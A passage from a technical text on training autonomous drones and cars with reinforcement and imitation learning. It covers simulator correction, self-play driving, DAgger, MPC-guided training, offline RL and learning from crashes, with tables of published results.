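The perception system estimates the drone's position by combining camera and motion sensor data with the output of a network that detects the corners of the gates. A small policy network then converts the estimate into a thrust and rates of rotation. Training rewarded the policy for progress towards the next gate and for keeping that gate in view, since losing sight of it makes the position estimate worse.

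Kaufmann and colleagues started from a detailed simulator, which even included the lag of the motors:

dΩ/dt = (Ω_target − Ω) / k

Ω is the motor's speed, and k is a time constant, the number of seconds the motor takes to complete about 63% of a requested change in speed. Without this equation, the simulated drone could change its thrust instantly, and the policy would learn to rely on that.

Even so, a policy trained purely in simulation flew poorly on the real drone until they corrected the simulator with real flight data:

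1. They trained a first policy in simulation and flew it around the real track, using motion capture to tell it where it was.
2. During these flights they recorded the drone's true position, the estimate from its onboard sensors, and how it responded to commands.
3. They fitted models to the differences between simulation and reality. The errors in perception were largely random, so they used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a spread of values. The errors in the physics mostly repeated under the same conditions, so they predicted each one from the most similar recorded situations.
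4. They added both models to the simulator and continued training there.

This method makes the simulator more like the real vehicle, whereas domain randomization widens the range of simulated vehicles until it covers the real one. The method needs only a few real flights, and a policy that already flies tolerably can make them.

Swift then raced three champion pilots over three laps of a 75-metre track with seven gates. The pilots had practised on the track for a week. Swift won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. It also set the fastest race time, by half a second. Conventional planners and MPC had matched or beaten Swift in idealized conditions, with simple physics and a perfectly known position, but their performance collapsed once those assumptions failed.

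Four of Swift's ten losses came from hitting the opponent, four from hitting a gate, and two from being slower. It therefore lost 8 of its 25 races, or 32%, to collisions, a rate that is tolerable only in a race. Some of these collisions came from the objective rather than the simulator. Swift had no information about its opponent and always flew for the fastest expected time, whereas a human pilot with a clear lead can slow down to avoid a crash.

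The comparison with humans was not quite even. Swift reacted in about 40 milliseconds, against 220 for expert pilots, and it could measure its own acceleration. The pilots had a camera with four times the frame rate, and they could carry on after a crash, which Swift had not trained to do. They could also cope with a change in lighting, which could make Swift fail. The correction data came from the track on which Swift raced, so the results are little evidence of how it would perform where nobody can install motion capture first.

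Later work has moved in that direction. In April 2025 the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League and the Drone Champions League held an autonomous drone competition with a $1 million prize pool. *MonoRace* (2026) describes the winning system, which used a single camera instead of a stereo camera like Swift's. *SkyDreamer* (2025) counts the event among those where drones have beaten human world champions. Its own system went further by removing the separate position estimate. The policy turns rough masks of the gates in the camera image directly into motor commands, and it flew an inverted loop on a real drone with all computation on board.

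Human pilots still beat autonomous drones in some settings. In *On Your Own* (2025), which studied racing in arenas without external tracking, the human pilot lapped in 5.04 seconds and reached 92 km/h, while the autonomous drone took 5.60 seconds and reached 76 km/h. The paper lists safety and transfer from simulation among the open problems.

### Cars that practise against copies of themselves

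A racing drone mostly has to cope with physics. The physics is easier for a car at ordinary speeds, but the car has to deal with other drivers, so the simulator must include them. The simplest way is to replay recorded traffic, but recorded cars follow the same paths whatever the policy does. In a *closed-loop simulation*, the surroundings react to the policy's actions. Rule-based cars can react by slowing down for the car ahead, although they handle little else.

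In *self-play*, the policy also drives the other cars, each with its own observation and destination. All the cars act at the same time, the simulator moves them, and every car's experience contributes to the next update. As the policy improves, the traffic around it improves too, and nobody has to design increasingly hard situations by hand.

Copies of one policy might all drive the same way, which would make them poor training partners for each other. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, avoided this by giving each car random weights for collisions, comfort and the other parts of the reward. The policy receives these weights as an input, so the same network can drive cautiously in one car and aggressively in another.

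Gigaflow made this approach popular. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained its policy on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving, using a simulator that produces 42 years of experience an hour on one machine with eight graphics processors. The policy learned without human driving data, yet it beat the previous best results on three benchmarks. The researchers also report an average of 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents in simulation. Dividing the 3 million km mentioned earlier by that time gives an average speed of about 20 km/h. If the training traffic moved at the same speed, 1.6 billion km is about 9,300 years of driving, which one such machine could simulate in about nine days.

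Self-play can thus make driving errors extremely rare in the simulator where the policy trained, but it is less clear how far these numbers apply elsewhere. *TerraZero* (2026) points out that Gigaflow's maps were entirely synthetic and that its vehicles all had the same dynamics. *Pictura* (2026) notes that Gigaflow's policy relies on exact data about its surroundings that onboard sensors can rarely, if ever, provide. Sisask and colleagues, using public software, did not reach Gigaflow's performance.

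Rowe and colleagues addressed the sensor problem. Direct self-play from images takes a great deal of compute, because networks that process images are slow and RL needs billions of steps. They first trained a small teacher, modelled on Gigaflow, for 25 billion steps, giving it exact positions instead of images. A camera-based student then drove all the cars in the simulator and learned to copy what the teacher would have done in each situation. In a test with a small network, this reached a reasonable driving score in about 3,000 times fewer steps than RL from images.

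The student's simulated world contains only coloured boxes for vehicles and people, strips for lane markings and small spheres for traffic lights. To prepare the student for real images, Rowe and colleagues paired camera pictures with box drawings of the same scenes. They froze the part of the network that plans and retrained only the part that interprets images, until a picture produced nearly the same internal features as its drawing. A simpler version of the student trained this way scored 33.2 on HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator reconstructed from real street scenes. Without the matching of internal features, the score fell to 18.5, and letting the planning part change as well lowered it to 15.8.

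*DriveZero* (2026), from the carmaker Xiaomi, also uses a teacher and a student. The teacher, DriveRL, trained in up to 196,608 simulated worlds at once on 96 graphics processors. Its 2,400 updates took 21 hours and covered roughly 330 years of driving. The student, also called DriveZero, uses only cameras and learned from the teacher's trajectories without training in a simulator. The table compares both camera-based systems on HUGSIM. The table's imitation policy has the same network design as Rowe and colleagues' student but learned from human driving.

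| Policy | Share of route completed | Overall score | Score on "extreme" scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human driving | 49.8% | 35.7 | 32.5 |
| Rowe and colleagues | 50.1% | 38.5 | 21.6 |
| *DriveZero* | 53.9% | 39.4 | 28.7 |
| *DriveZero*, with extra simulated scenes | 54.5% | 46.6 | 27.6 |

Learning from RL teachers clearly helps on average, but even the best of these policies completes little more than half of its route. The imitation policy appeared to do better in the extreme scenes, in which other cars try to cause a collision, but Rowe and colleagues found that it often escaped by driving fast, while their policy yielded and got stuck. Across all scenes, the imitation policy collided at an average of 19 km/h and theirs at 7 km/h.

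DriveRL, which receives exact positions, scored 94.25 out of 100 on one standard set of nuPlan scenes with reacting traffic, against 93.80 for Gigaflow. Its collision component on that set was 98.57. If every missing point represents a collision, DriveRL hit something in about one of every 70 15-second scenes. At 30 km/h, that is about one crash every 9 km. Some of those crashes may be artefacts, because nuPlan's pedestrians follow recordings and don't step out of the way. Even so, a policy can have a high overall score and still crash far too often for a road trial.

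Xiaomi also reports that the camera-based DriveZero beats a human driver on the NAVSIM benchmark, by 95.3 to 94.8. DriveZero earned the higher total by getting further in the four seconds that the test simulates, scoring 92.5 for progress against the human's 87.5. It drove slightly less safely, scoring 99.2 for avoiding collisions against the human's 100.

### What has reached real roads

Xiaomi put DriveRL on a small fleet of vehicles, using conventional modules to detect road users, map the lanes and supply the route. The camera-only planner did not drive these vehicles. For this version, Xiaomi trained the policy in self-play on scenes from its own recordings, randomized the simulator extensively and mixed in real errors from the onboard perception system. The policy drove on a crowded urban road.

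That shows the transfer can work, but Xiaomi gives no distance, intervention count or collision figures, so we can't tell how often the policy fails. A small fleet would also need a long time to collect enough data to tell. Human drivers in San Francisco average about 24,800 km between crashes, even counting minor ones that nobody reports to the police, so 10,000 km without a crash would prove very little about the policy's safety.

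Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has vastly more road experience but has published less about its training. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* is the company's own account of what it calls an inner learning loop:

1. A learned simulator creates traffic scenes, including rare ones such as potential collisions and bad weather.
2. The driving policy acts, and the simulated road users respond.
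3. A learned critic judges the driving.
4. The policy receives rewards or penalties and improves by RL.

Waymo's critic evaluates driving in general, so it is not necessarily a safety critic. Waymo trains large versions of all three models, then trains smaller ones to imitate them because the large versions are too slow to run in a car. A separate onboard layer checks the policy's planned path before the car follows it.

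Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) mentions tens of billions of simulated miles and argues that, without a robust critic, the driver risks "grading its own homework." The argument is reasonable, but the first account describes the driver, simulator and critic as adaptations of the same model. If that model represents a rare object incorrectly, the simulator may portray it wrongly, the driver may fail to respond to it and the critic may miss the error. Waymo's good safety record doesn't rule this out, because it reflects the whole system, including lidar, radar, detailed maps and onboard checks. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of it comes from RL in simulation.

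### How a simulator misleads a policy

A policy can learn to exploit errors in a simulator's physics. DriveRL's simulator uses a kinematic bicycle model, which assumes that the wheels always roll exactly where they point. Ordinary tyres begin to slide at a sideways acceleration of roughly 1 g. Under DriveRL's published steering limits, a simulated car at 50 km/h that steers as hard as it can passes 1 g after about 0.2 seconds and 2.7 g after half a second. The reward includes comfort, but half a second of zero comfort lowers it by at most about 0.03, while a collision lowers it by at least 1. Policy search could therefore produce emergency swerves that no real car could make, though no one has observed this in DriveRL. Engineers can check for this by testing whether the policy often acts at the edge of its permitted range and whether its score drops sharply in a second simulator. The remedies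 are a better tyre model, randomized grip and a limit on sideways acceleration.

Gaps in a simulator's scoring can do similar damage. The nuPlan score doesn't penalize running red lights, and neither did the reward used to train the reported DriveRL policy. In a separate experiment, Xiaomi added a reward for obeying traffic lights. Violations fell from 3.88% to 2.03%, but all six nuPlan scores fell too, so a team choosing between the policies by benchmark score would have picked the one that ran more red lights.

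Randomization can look bad for the same reason. Xiaomi's self-play policy averaged 93.11 on nuPlan when trained without disturbances, and 92.29 when trained with gaps in the observation history, noise in the vehicle's motion and sudden braking by cars ahead. Those disturbances prepare a policy for conditions that the benchmark doesn't contain, so the scores reflect their drawbacks but not their benefits.

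Simulated traffic distorts training when it yields too little or too much. A recorded car can't react, so it may drive into the back of a policy that brakes sensibly, which teaches the policy not to brake. Rule-based cars that always make room teach it to push in. Choosing when to add cars to a scene is also difficult. In DriveRL's simulator, a car that enters the recording late appears only if the policy is within 5 metres of where the human driver was at that moment. This prevents cars from appearing on top of the policy's car, but a policy that falls behind the recording meets less traffic.

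A score that depends heavily on how the other cars behave is a warning sign. On one nuPlan set, replaying the human driver's path scored 93.53 when the other cars followed their recorded paths and 80.32 when they reacted. The score fell because the other cars no longer did what the driver had responded to, and the replayed path couldn't adjust. Beating the replay in reacting traffic is therefore much easier than beating a person.

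Self-play makes traffic react, but not necessarily the way people do. Copies of a policy can settle on conventions that work among themselves but confuse other drivers. A developer can detect this by testing the policy among recorded human drivers or separately trained policies. In Xiaomi's own comparison, self-play had almost no benefit on nuPlan, where the other cars follow simple rules, so a benchmark of that kind won't reveal the problem. One remedy is to keep the policy close to human behaviour during training. *SPACeR* does this with a large model of human driving that scores how human-like each action is. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) uses a small amount of recorded driving for the same purpose.

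Delay is a more mundane problem, but a serious one. At 100 km/h, a drone travels more than a metre in Swift's 40 milliseconds of reaction time. Without delay, the helicopter with b = 1 and k = 1 removes its error in a single step. If each correction instead responds to the error one step earlier, an error that starts at 1 goes 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1 and repeats that cycle indefinitely. With k = 2/3 and the same delay, the helicopter still swings, but less each time. So if a policy is smooth in simulation but oscillates on the vehicle, the simulator is probably missing a delay. The engineer should measure the delay, add it to the simulator and vary it during training.

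Aerodynamic effects missing from the simulator tend to produce errors that repeat, such as always drifting wide in the same fast turn. Plotting the simulator's prediction errors against speed and commands will usually reveal any such pattern, and a learned correction like Swift's can account for it. If the errors look random, the policy has to tolerate them, and adding noise in training is the better remedy.

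The hardest hazards to deal with are those that nobody put in the simulator, because simulated tests can't reveal them. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated world of boxes can't represent debris, unusual obstacles, weather or lighting. Their teacher also knows about road users that the student can't see, so it may demonstrate a confident manoeuvre near a parked van that depends on knowing what is behind the van. More varied scenes and images help with hazards that somebody has thought of. To deal with other hazards, the developer has to look for clusters of real failures in conditions missing from training, keep the vehicle out of those conditions until the simulator includes them, and be suspicious if the policy seems equally confident everywhere.

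## Learning from logged driving and from expert controllers

A policy can learn from recordings of an *expert controller*, which is either a person or a planner, so it doesn't have to drive while it learns. A good expert rarely crashes, so the recordings can be made on a real vehicle, and carmakers often have them already.

### How small errors compound

The simplest form of *imitation learning* is *behaviour cloning*. An engineer records what the expert observed and did, then trains a network to predict the action from the observation. This requires no reward design and no trial and error.

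When the network drives, its errors can compound. Suppose it steers slightly too far to the right, so that the car is closer to the kerb than the expert ever was. The recordings contain no example of how to get back, so the network's next error is likely to be bigger and to take the car even further from anything in the recordings. Researchers call this mismatch between training and driving *covariate shift*.

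Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage. Let ε be the probability that the network picks a different action from the expert in the situations the expert encounters. Let T be the number of steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and J the expected total cost. Then

J(network) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

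One factor of T arises because the first mistake can come at any of the T steps, and the other because every later step may go wrong too. Suppose a network makes ten decisions a second and errs on one in a thousand. If it never recovers from a mistake, it spends an average of 41 of the 300 steps in a 30-second drive off course. In a 60-second drive, the average rises to 149 of 600 steps, 3.6 times as many. A network that recovered at once would average 0.3 bad steps in the short drive and 0.6 in the long one.

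More recordings of good driving don't fix this. Ross and colleagues trained a controller to steer a kart in a video game by copying a person's laps. Adding laps did not make it fall off the track less often, because the laps were all similar and didn't show how to recover. The Register (2018) described the same weakness in a Waymo network that learned from the equivalent of 30 million examples. The network responded properly to stop signs and traffic lights, but it often got stuck behind parked cars or crashed into them. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) still lists covariate shift as a structural limit of imitation, along with the dependence on costly expert data and the rarity of critical events in that data.

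### DAgger

The obvious fix is to get the expert's advice on the situations that the network gets itself into. Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), does this:

1. The expert drives, and a first network learns from the recording.
2. The network drives, and the algorithm records every situation it reaches.
3. The expert labels each situation with the action it would have taken there.
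4. A new network trains on these examples together with all the earlier ones.
5. The algorithm repeats steps 2 to 4 and keeps the network that does best in validation.

After 15 rounds of one lap each, the kart no longer fell off the track. Ross and colleagues also tested DAgger on a version of Super Mario Bros., where behaviour cloning often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped from further back, so its recordings contained no examples of getting unstuck. Mario also got stuck with DAgger's early networks, but the expert labelled those situations and later networks learned to escape.

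DAgger's bound, leaving out a constant, is

J(network) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

Here ε measures disagreement in situations that the networks reach during training. The new term u is the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. When a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for behaviour cloning. A car can recover from drifting towards the kerb but not from pulling out in front of a lorry, so DAgger's guarantee is weakest for the most dangerous mistakes.

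Step 2 is also dangerous because it puts a half-trained network in control. The game puts a fallen kart back on the track, but a real drone that crashes may be beyond repair. DAgger can reduce the risk in early rounds by letting the expert choose some of the actions, but the network still has to take over as training goes on. On a real car, it would need a safety driver ready to intervene.

### Letting MPC fly

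Zhang and colleagues avoided this danger by never letting the network fly during training. Their method is a form of *guided policy search*, in which a control algorithm solves the task from several start states, a network learns to match the solutions, and the two adjust to each other until they agree. Earlier versions planned each flight in advance, so a modelling error could cause a crash. Zhang and colleagues used MPC instead, which replans throughout the flight:

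1. *Plan each flight offline.* The method uses an approximate model of the drone to work out a complete flight from each start position.
2. *Fly with MPC.* MPC receives the drone's exact state, which a motion-capture system could supply, and tries to pass through the same states as the offline plan.
3. *Train the network.* The network learns to produce MPC's rotor speeds from the onboard readings recorded during the flight.
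4. *Estimate the network's preferences.* MPC plans in terms of positions, which the network never receives. The method therefore fits a simple formula that predicts the network's action from the drone's state.
5. *Adjust the penalties and repeat.* Zhang and colleagues ran five rounds.

The penalties draw MPC and the network together. At each step, the offline plan minimizes

ℓ(x, u) + ν · D(p, π) − λ · u

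The first term is the ordinary cost of flying badly or getting too close to an obstacle. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the planned controller p and the network π choose the same actions with the same probabilities, and grows as they differ. The weight ν sets how much this difference matters. The multipliers λ work like the self-adjusting weight on safety cost, but they correct persistent differences between the average actions of the two controllers. MPC's cost and the network's training objective include similar terms.

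The expert should compromise because it can act on information that the network lacks. For example, the drone's laser rangefinders reach 5 metres, but MPC, with full information, could start to swerve around a pillar 8 metres away. The network can't learn to do this because it can't detect the pillar yet. The penalty discourages such a swerve, so MPC tends towards flights that the network can reproduce.

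Zhang and colleagues trained networks to pass a single pillar and to fly down a straight hallway, then tested them in a forest of pillars and a winding hallway. They also made MPC's model inaccurate by adding 50 grams to the drone, giving the two rotors on one side an 8% speed error, or rounding every parameter in the model to one significant digit. The table compares the full method with a version that flew the offline controllers without replanning.

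| Training task and model error | Crashes in training, offline | Crashes in training, full method | Test flight, offline | Test flight, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pillar, none | 1 | 0 | 56.9 s | 53.4 s |
| Pillar, extra weight | 1 | 0 | 11.3 s | 34.4 s |
| Pillar, rotor error | 46 | 0 | 60.0 s | 95.7 s |
| Pillar, rounded parameters | too many to finish | 0 | – | 60.5 s |
| Hallway, none | 0 | 0 | 46.2 s | 35.2 s |
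| Hallway, extra weight | 0 | 0 | 21.7 s | 31.8 s |
| Hallway, rotor error | 76 | 0 | 26.0 s | 28.5 s |
| Hallway, rounded parameters | too many to finish | 0 | – | 55.2 s |

The full method never crashed in training, over 360 flights per condition past the pillar and 120 in the hallway. Replanning was the main reason, since a simpler version in which MPC minimized the original flying cost plus the penalties, without following the offline plan, crashed in only one of the eight conditions.

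The finished networks are much less impressive. They flew for between 30 and 90 seconds on average, and the results varied widely between flights. They flew longer in the forest when MPC's model had the rotor error than when it was correct, which suggests that the test times are noisy. The forest was harder than anything in training, so this is partly a test of generalization, but safe training clearly didn't produce a safe policy. All the training and testing took place in simulation, including the flights with the wrong model.

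### An expert that adapts

MPC-guided policy search has to return the drone to the same start states again and again. That is awkward outside a laboratory, and impossible if the surroundings include, say, a moving crowd. Kahn, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *PLATO*, removed this requirement. Their method computes two MPC solutions at every step. The vehicle carries out the action from one of them, which minimizes

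J(x) + w · D(MPC, network)

J(x) is the expected future cost from the current state, and w is the weight on agreeing with the network. The network learns from the action given by the other solution, which leaves out the penalty. PLATO therefore visits situations much like those the network would reach, as DAgger does, but labels them with the actions the expert would choose without the penalty.

A simplified example with made-up numbers shows how PLATO avoids collisions. Suppose MPC alone would fly straight ahead, the network would turn 10° to the left, and the penalty for disagreement is the square of the difference in degrees. A second penalty applies to the turn itself, and the drone flies the angle that minimizes the sum. In open space, let the second penalty be 0.1 times the square of the turn. The best turn is then 9.1°, close to the network's choice. With a tree on the left, let the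 second penalty be 10 times the square of the turn. The best turn drops to 0.9°, and the drone misses the tree.

Kahn and colleagues prove that the network's extra cost grows in proportion to T, as in DAgger, even though their network never flies during training. But the proof assumes that MPC stays close to the network in every state, and closer on longer flights. If the network is about to hit a tree, MPC can't stay that close and also avoid the tree. In practice, they raised w from zero until MPC's own flying began to get worse, which gives up some of the guarantee in return for safety. That seems like the right choice, but it means that the evidence for the method has to come mostly from experiments.

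In those experiments, a simulated quadrotor flew through a canyon at 6 metres per second and a forest at 2, using laser distance readings or a 100-pixel camera image. PLATO averaged less than one crash per training round, about the same as ordinary MPC. DAgger crashed substantially more once the network did more of the flying. Some versions of DAgger eventually produced policies about as good as PLATO's, but they learned more slowly and crashed more during training. The difference was largest when training switched from the canyon to the forest partway through. Networks that had learned only the canyon crashed many times under DAgger, while PLATO still averaged less than one crash per round because MPC took a different action when the network's was dangerous.

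Each round was only two minutes of flight, however, so less than one crash per round could still mean almost 30 crashes an hour. PLATO is also no safer than the MPC it relies on.

Stevšić, Nägeli and colleagues (2019), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Path Following and Obstacle Avoidance Behavior for Quadrotors*, added a limit on where the drone may explore. An engineer draws a few short example paths, each with clear space around it, and MPC flies the drone along them. In some flights, MPC also steers toward the states that the current network would reach. The method predicts these states by simulating the network over MPC's whole planning horizon, whereas PLATO considers only the network's next action. A penalty on distance from the path keeps the drone inside the clear space.

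The weight on that penalty can be too low or too high. With a weight of 0.1, the drone strayed far from the paths, and the finished policy collided in tests. At 25, the drone explored too little to learn how to correct its errors, and the policy also collided. At 10, there were no collisions in training or testing. When Stevšić and colleagues let the half-trained network fly the drone directly, it crashed during training.

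Their MPC also follows a path without a timetable. An MPC that must reach each point at a set time may speed up at a given spot on one flight and slow down there on the next, which gives the network contradictory examples. In simulation, policies trained without a timetable flew an average of 183 metres through an obstacle course, compared with 42 metres for policies trained with one.

Stevšić and colleagues trained their policy on a real drone using only 12 example paths. The policy then flew a circular course with three obstacles without colliding. Motion capture supplied the distances that the drone's laser would have measured, so the test didn't include real sensor errors. In simulation, the policy began to output invalid numbers instead of commands when the obstacles were 50% wider than in training. MPC can keep the training flights safe, but it can't protect the drone from obstacles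 that the network first encounters when flying without it.

### Adding a reward to human driving

For cars, the expert is usually a person, and the recordings can be enormous. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used more than 160,000 km of driving that Waymo had recorded in San Francisco. They trained a policy to maximize

E[total reward] + λ · E[log π(a | s)]

The first average is over simulated drives. The second is over the recordings, and it is high when the policy assigns a high probability to the action a that the human took in situation s. The weight λ is fixed. The recordings guide the policy in familiar situations, but in unfamiliar ones it has to rely mostly on the reward. The reward can therefore be very simple. It penalizes the car for coming within a metre of another road user or the edge of the road, and the penalty grows as the car gets closer.

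Lu and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict in which 10-second scenes one of Waymo's planners would have a collision or near miss. The table shows how often policies trained with four methods on the hardest 10% of scenes hit something or left the road in simulation. Closed-loop imitation trains the policy in a simulator, where its own actions affect what happens next, but it still includes no reward for safety.

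| Method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | All scenes | Progress compared with human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 2.71% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.20% | 2.45% | 97% |
| RL alone | 4.33% | 4.11% | 3.66% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and RL | 2.59% | 2.01% | 1.76% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest 1% of scenes, the combination of imitation and RL failed 38% less often than closed-loop imitation. On all scenes it failed slightly more often, though the gap is within the variation between training runs. It also drove a shorter distance, which tends to lower the failure rate by itself. The evidence supports adding RL for difficult scenes, but not replacing a good imitation policy everywhere.

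The choice of training scenes mattered about as much as the algorithm. Behaviour cloning failed on 9.74% of the hardest scenes when it trained on all the recordings, and on 5.79% when it trained on only the hardest 10%. Its failure rate rose to 7.66% when it trained on only the hardest 1%, because it no longer had enough examples of ordinary driving.

A failure rate of 2.81% also means one failure every six minutes. Some of these failures occurred because the other cars in the simulator replayed their recordings and could not react to the policy's car. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of the combined policy and 40 of closed-loop imitation. In 15 of the combined policy's failures, a replayed road user ran into the policy's car after it had departed from the recording, compared with 6 for closed-loop imitation. In another 7, the combined policy strayed into the wrong lane or merged badly,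 which happened in none of the closed-loop imitation failures. The reward contained nothing about lanes, so RL did not penalize the policy for leaving the correct one.

### Correcting a model after imitation

Lu and colleagues trained with both objectives at once. The alternative is *fine-tuning*, which takes a finished imitation model and improves it by RL in a closed-loop simulation. The model already drives tolerably, so RL can use its rollouts to correct the remaining errors. In 2024, Peng, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Waymo's models of other road users this way in *Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine-tuning for Autonomous Driving*. The models scored better on a public test of simulated traffic and collided less often. That helps make better simulators, but it is only indirect evidence about a policy that controls a real car.

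Human corrections can also improve a finished model without any reward. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Human Driving*, had people watch three existing driving models in CARLA and take over by keyboard when a model made a mistake. A small network learned from these corrections, in the manner of DAgger, and also learned to estimate the probability P that a person would take over. The car then carries out

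P × (imitated human action) + (1 − P) × (original model's action)

The models' driving scores rose by 32% to 47%, and they broke fewer traffic rules. Blending two drivers is risky, though. If the original model steers left to pass a parked truck, the imitated human steers right, and P is 0.5, the car drives straight into the truck. Switching to one driver or the other would avoid this.

### Learning from the logs alone

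*Offline reinforcement learning* trains a policy on a fixed set of recordings, with no new driving, even in a simulator. It assigns rewards to what happened in the recordings and looks for a better policy than the one that produced them. It can learn to avoid bad driving in the recordings, such as a near miss, whereas behaviour cloning would copy it.

Most offline methods estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward after taking action a in situation s. A common update is

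Q(s, a) ← r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, γ is the discount factor, and the maximum is over all possible next actions a′. That maximum is where things go wrong. The recordings may contain thousands of examples of following a lorry and none of swerving into the oncoming lane. The network still produces an estimate for the swerve, which may be far too high, and the maximum favours whichever estimate is too high. In ordinary RL, the policy would try the swerve, crash and correct the estimate. Offline, nothing corrects it.

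The bias can be large. Suppose ten actions are missing from the recordings, all with a true value of 0, and the network's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The average error is 0, but the highest of the ten estimates is 1.54 on average. The update copies this excess into the estimate for the previous situation. If this happens at every step and γ is 0.99, the overestimate builds up to about 154.

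The usual remedy is to keep the policy near the recorded actions. Lu and colleagues give two examples. TD3+BC adds an imitation term to the objective, much like the one in their own method, and conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the value estimates for actions that the recordings don't support. Both reduce the chance of an untested swerve, but they also limit how far the policy can improve on the drivers it learned from. The recordings therefore have to include dangerous situations and good responses to them.

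### What each method needs

| Method | Who drives during training | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | The expert | Recordings that include recoveries from errors |
| DAgger | Increasingly, the policy | An expert that can label any situation, and a place where crashes do little harm |
| MPC-guided policy search | MPC | A fairly accurate model, exact state information and repeatable starts |
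| PLATO | MPC | A fairly accurate model and exact state information |
| Imitation with RL | The policy, in simulation | Recordings of difficult scenes, a simulator and a reward |
| Offline RL | Nobody, after the recording | Recordings with near-failures, and a way to score them |

The MPC-based methods suit drones better than cars. The physics of a quadrotor is well known, and engineers can put motion-capture cameras around a training site. After training, the policy can fly the drone elsewhere using the drone's own sensors. A car's physics is no harder to model, but engineers can't instrument a city in the same way, and MPC would also need to predict accurately what other people are about to do.

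Developers of self-driving cars have many recordings of driving but few of crashes. At the rate human drivers crash in San Francisco, 160,000 km of driving would include only six or seven crashes, so most of the information about danger has to come from near misses. Xu and colleagues suggest choosing training scenes by a weighted sum of how dangerous they are, how uncertain the current model is about them, and how different they are from the existing training data. The developer has to recalculate these scores as the policy improves, because the policy learns little from scenes it can already handle.

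## Learning on the real vehicle with few and mild failures

Some properties of a vehicle, such as how a certain tyre grips a certain floor, are hard to simulate and don't appear in existing recordings. Siegert, Ghignone and Magno (2026), in *Continual-RL for Generalization in Autonomous Racing on the RoboRacer Platform*, had this problem with a one-tenth-scale racing car. They fitted their simulator's tyre model to real driving data, but none of the policies they trained in the simulator worked on the car. They trained their successful policies entirely on the car.

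Training on a real vehicle leads to real collisions. A developer can use a vehicle that survives them, keep the collisions at low speed, have a person step in, or try to predict collisions.

### Crashing on purpose

In *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) crashed a hobby drone 11,500 times in 20 indoor environments over about 40 hours of flight. The drone had a cheap, replaceable protective hull. They reasoned that human pilots don't fly into avoidable obstacles, so recordings of human flying contain no examples of what to avoid.

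1. The drone takes off, picks a random direction and flies straight until its accelerometer registers a collision.
2. It returns to its starting point and picks another direction, and continues until it has a crash from which it can't recover.
3. The software labels the first images of each flight as safe for flying straight ahead and the last ones before the impact as unsafe. It ignores those in between.
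4. A network learns to predict the label from a single image.
5. The drone then flies using this network, and the crashes that still happen provide harder examples.

To steer, the software applies the network to the left part of the camera image, the whole image and the right part. If flying straight ahead looks safe enough, the drone moves forward while turning towards the side with the higher score. Otherwise it stops and turns until the way is clear. People wrote this steering rule, so the method is closer to ordinary supervised learning than to policy search.

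Gandhi and colleagues flew the drone five times in each of six test environments. They compared it with human pilots, who saw only the drone's camera image, and with a controller that used a network to estimate distances from the image. The table gives the average distance flown before a collision.

| Environment | Estimated distances | Trained on crashes | Human pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with glass door | 3.1 m | 27.9 m | 84.0 m |
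| Office floor | 14.0 m | 54.0 m | 99.9 m |
| Entrance hall | 13.4 m | 42.3 m | 119.6 m |
| Narrow hallway | 24.9 m | 115.2 m | 95.7 m |
| Hallway with chairs | 25.5 m | 86.9 m | 69.3 m |
| Hall with right-angle turns | 11.6 m | 22.4 m | 70.6 m |

The crash data helped most at the glass door, where distance estimates are often wrong because the camera sees through the glass. The drone had hit glass in training. It had also trained in two of the six environments, the office floor and the entrance hall, so only the other four test how well it flies in new places.

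Even in its best environment, the drone averaged only three and a half minutes between collisions. That is fine for a drone with a hull, but no one could collect data this way with a car. Crashing may not be the best way to collect data with a drone either. *Deep Learning and Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), a survey, describes a later network that predicted the distance to the nearest obstacle in three directions, which a drone can measure without hitting anything. A drone using this network flew 1.7 times as long without a collision as one using Gandhi and colleagues' network, and 4.6 times as long as one using a network that imitated an expert pilot.

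### Slowing down when the prediction is uncertain

Kahn and colleagues' 2017 work on collision avoidance accepted that the vehicle would hit things but tried to make it hit them slowly. Their vehicle learns to predict collisions, and MPC uses the predictions to choose what to do:

1. A network receives the camera image and a planned sequence of commands for the next second or two. It outputs a score f, which the logistic function L(f) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ) converts into a probability of collision.
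2. MPC chooses the cheapest plan from a fixed list. For the drone, the list contains 190 straight flights at various speeds and angles.
3. After a round of driving or flying, the software cuts the recordings into short pieces and labels each one according to whether it contains a collision. The network then trains on all the pieces collected so far.

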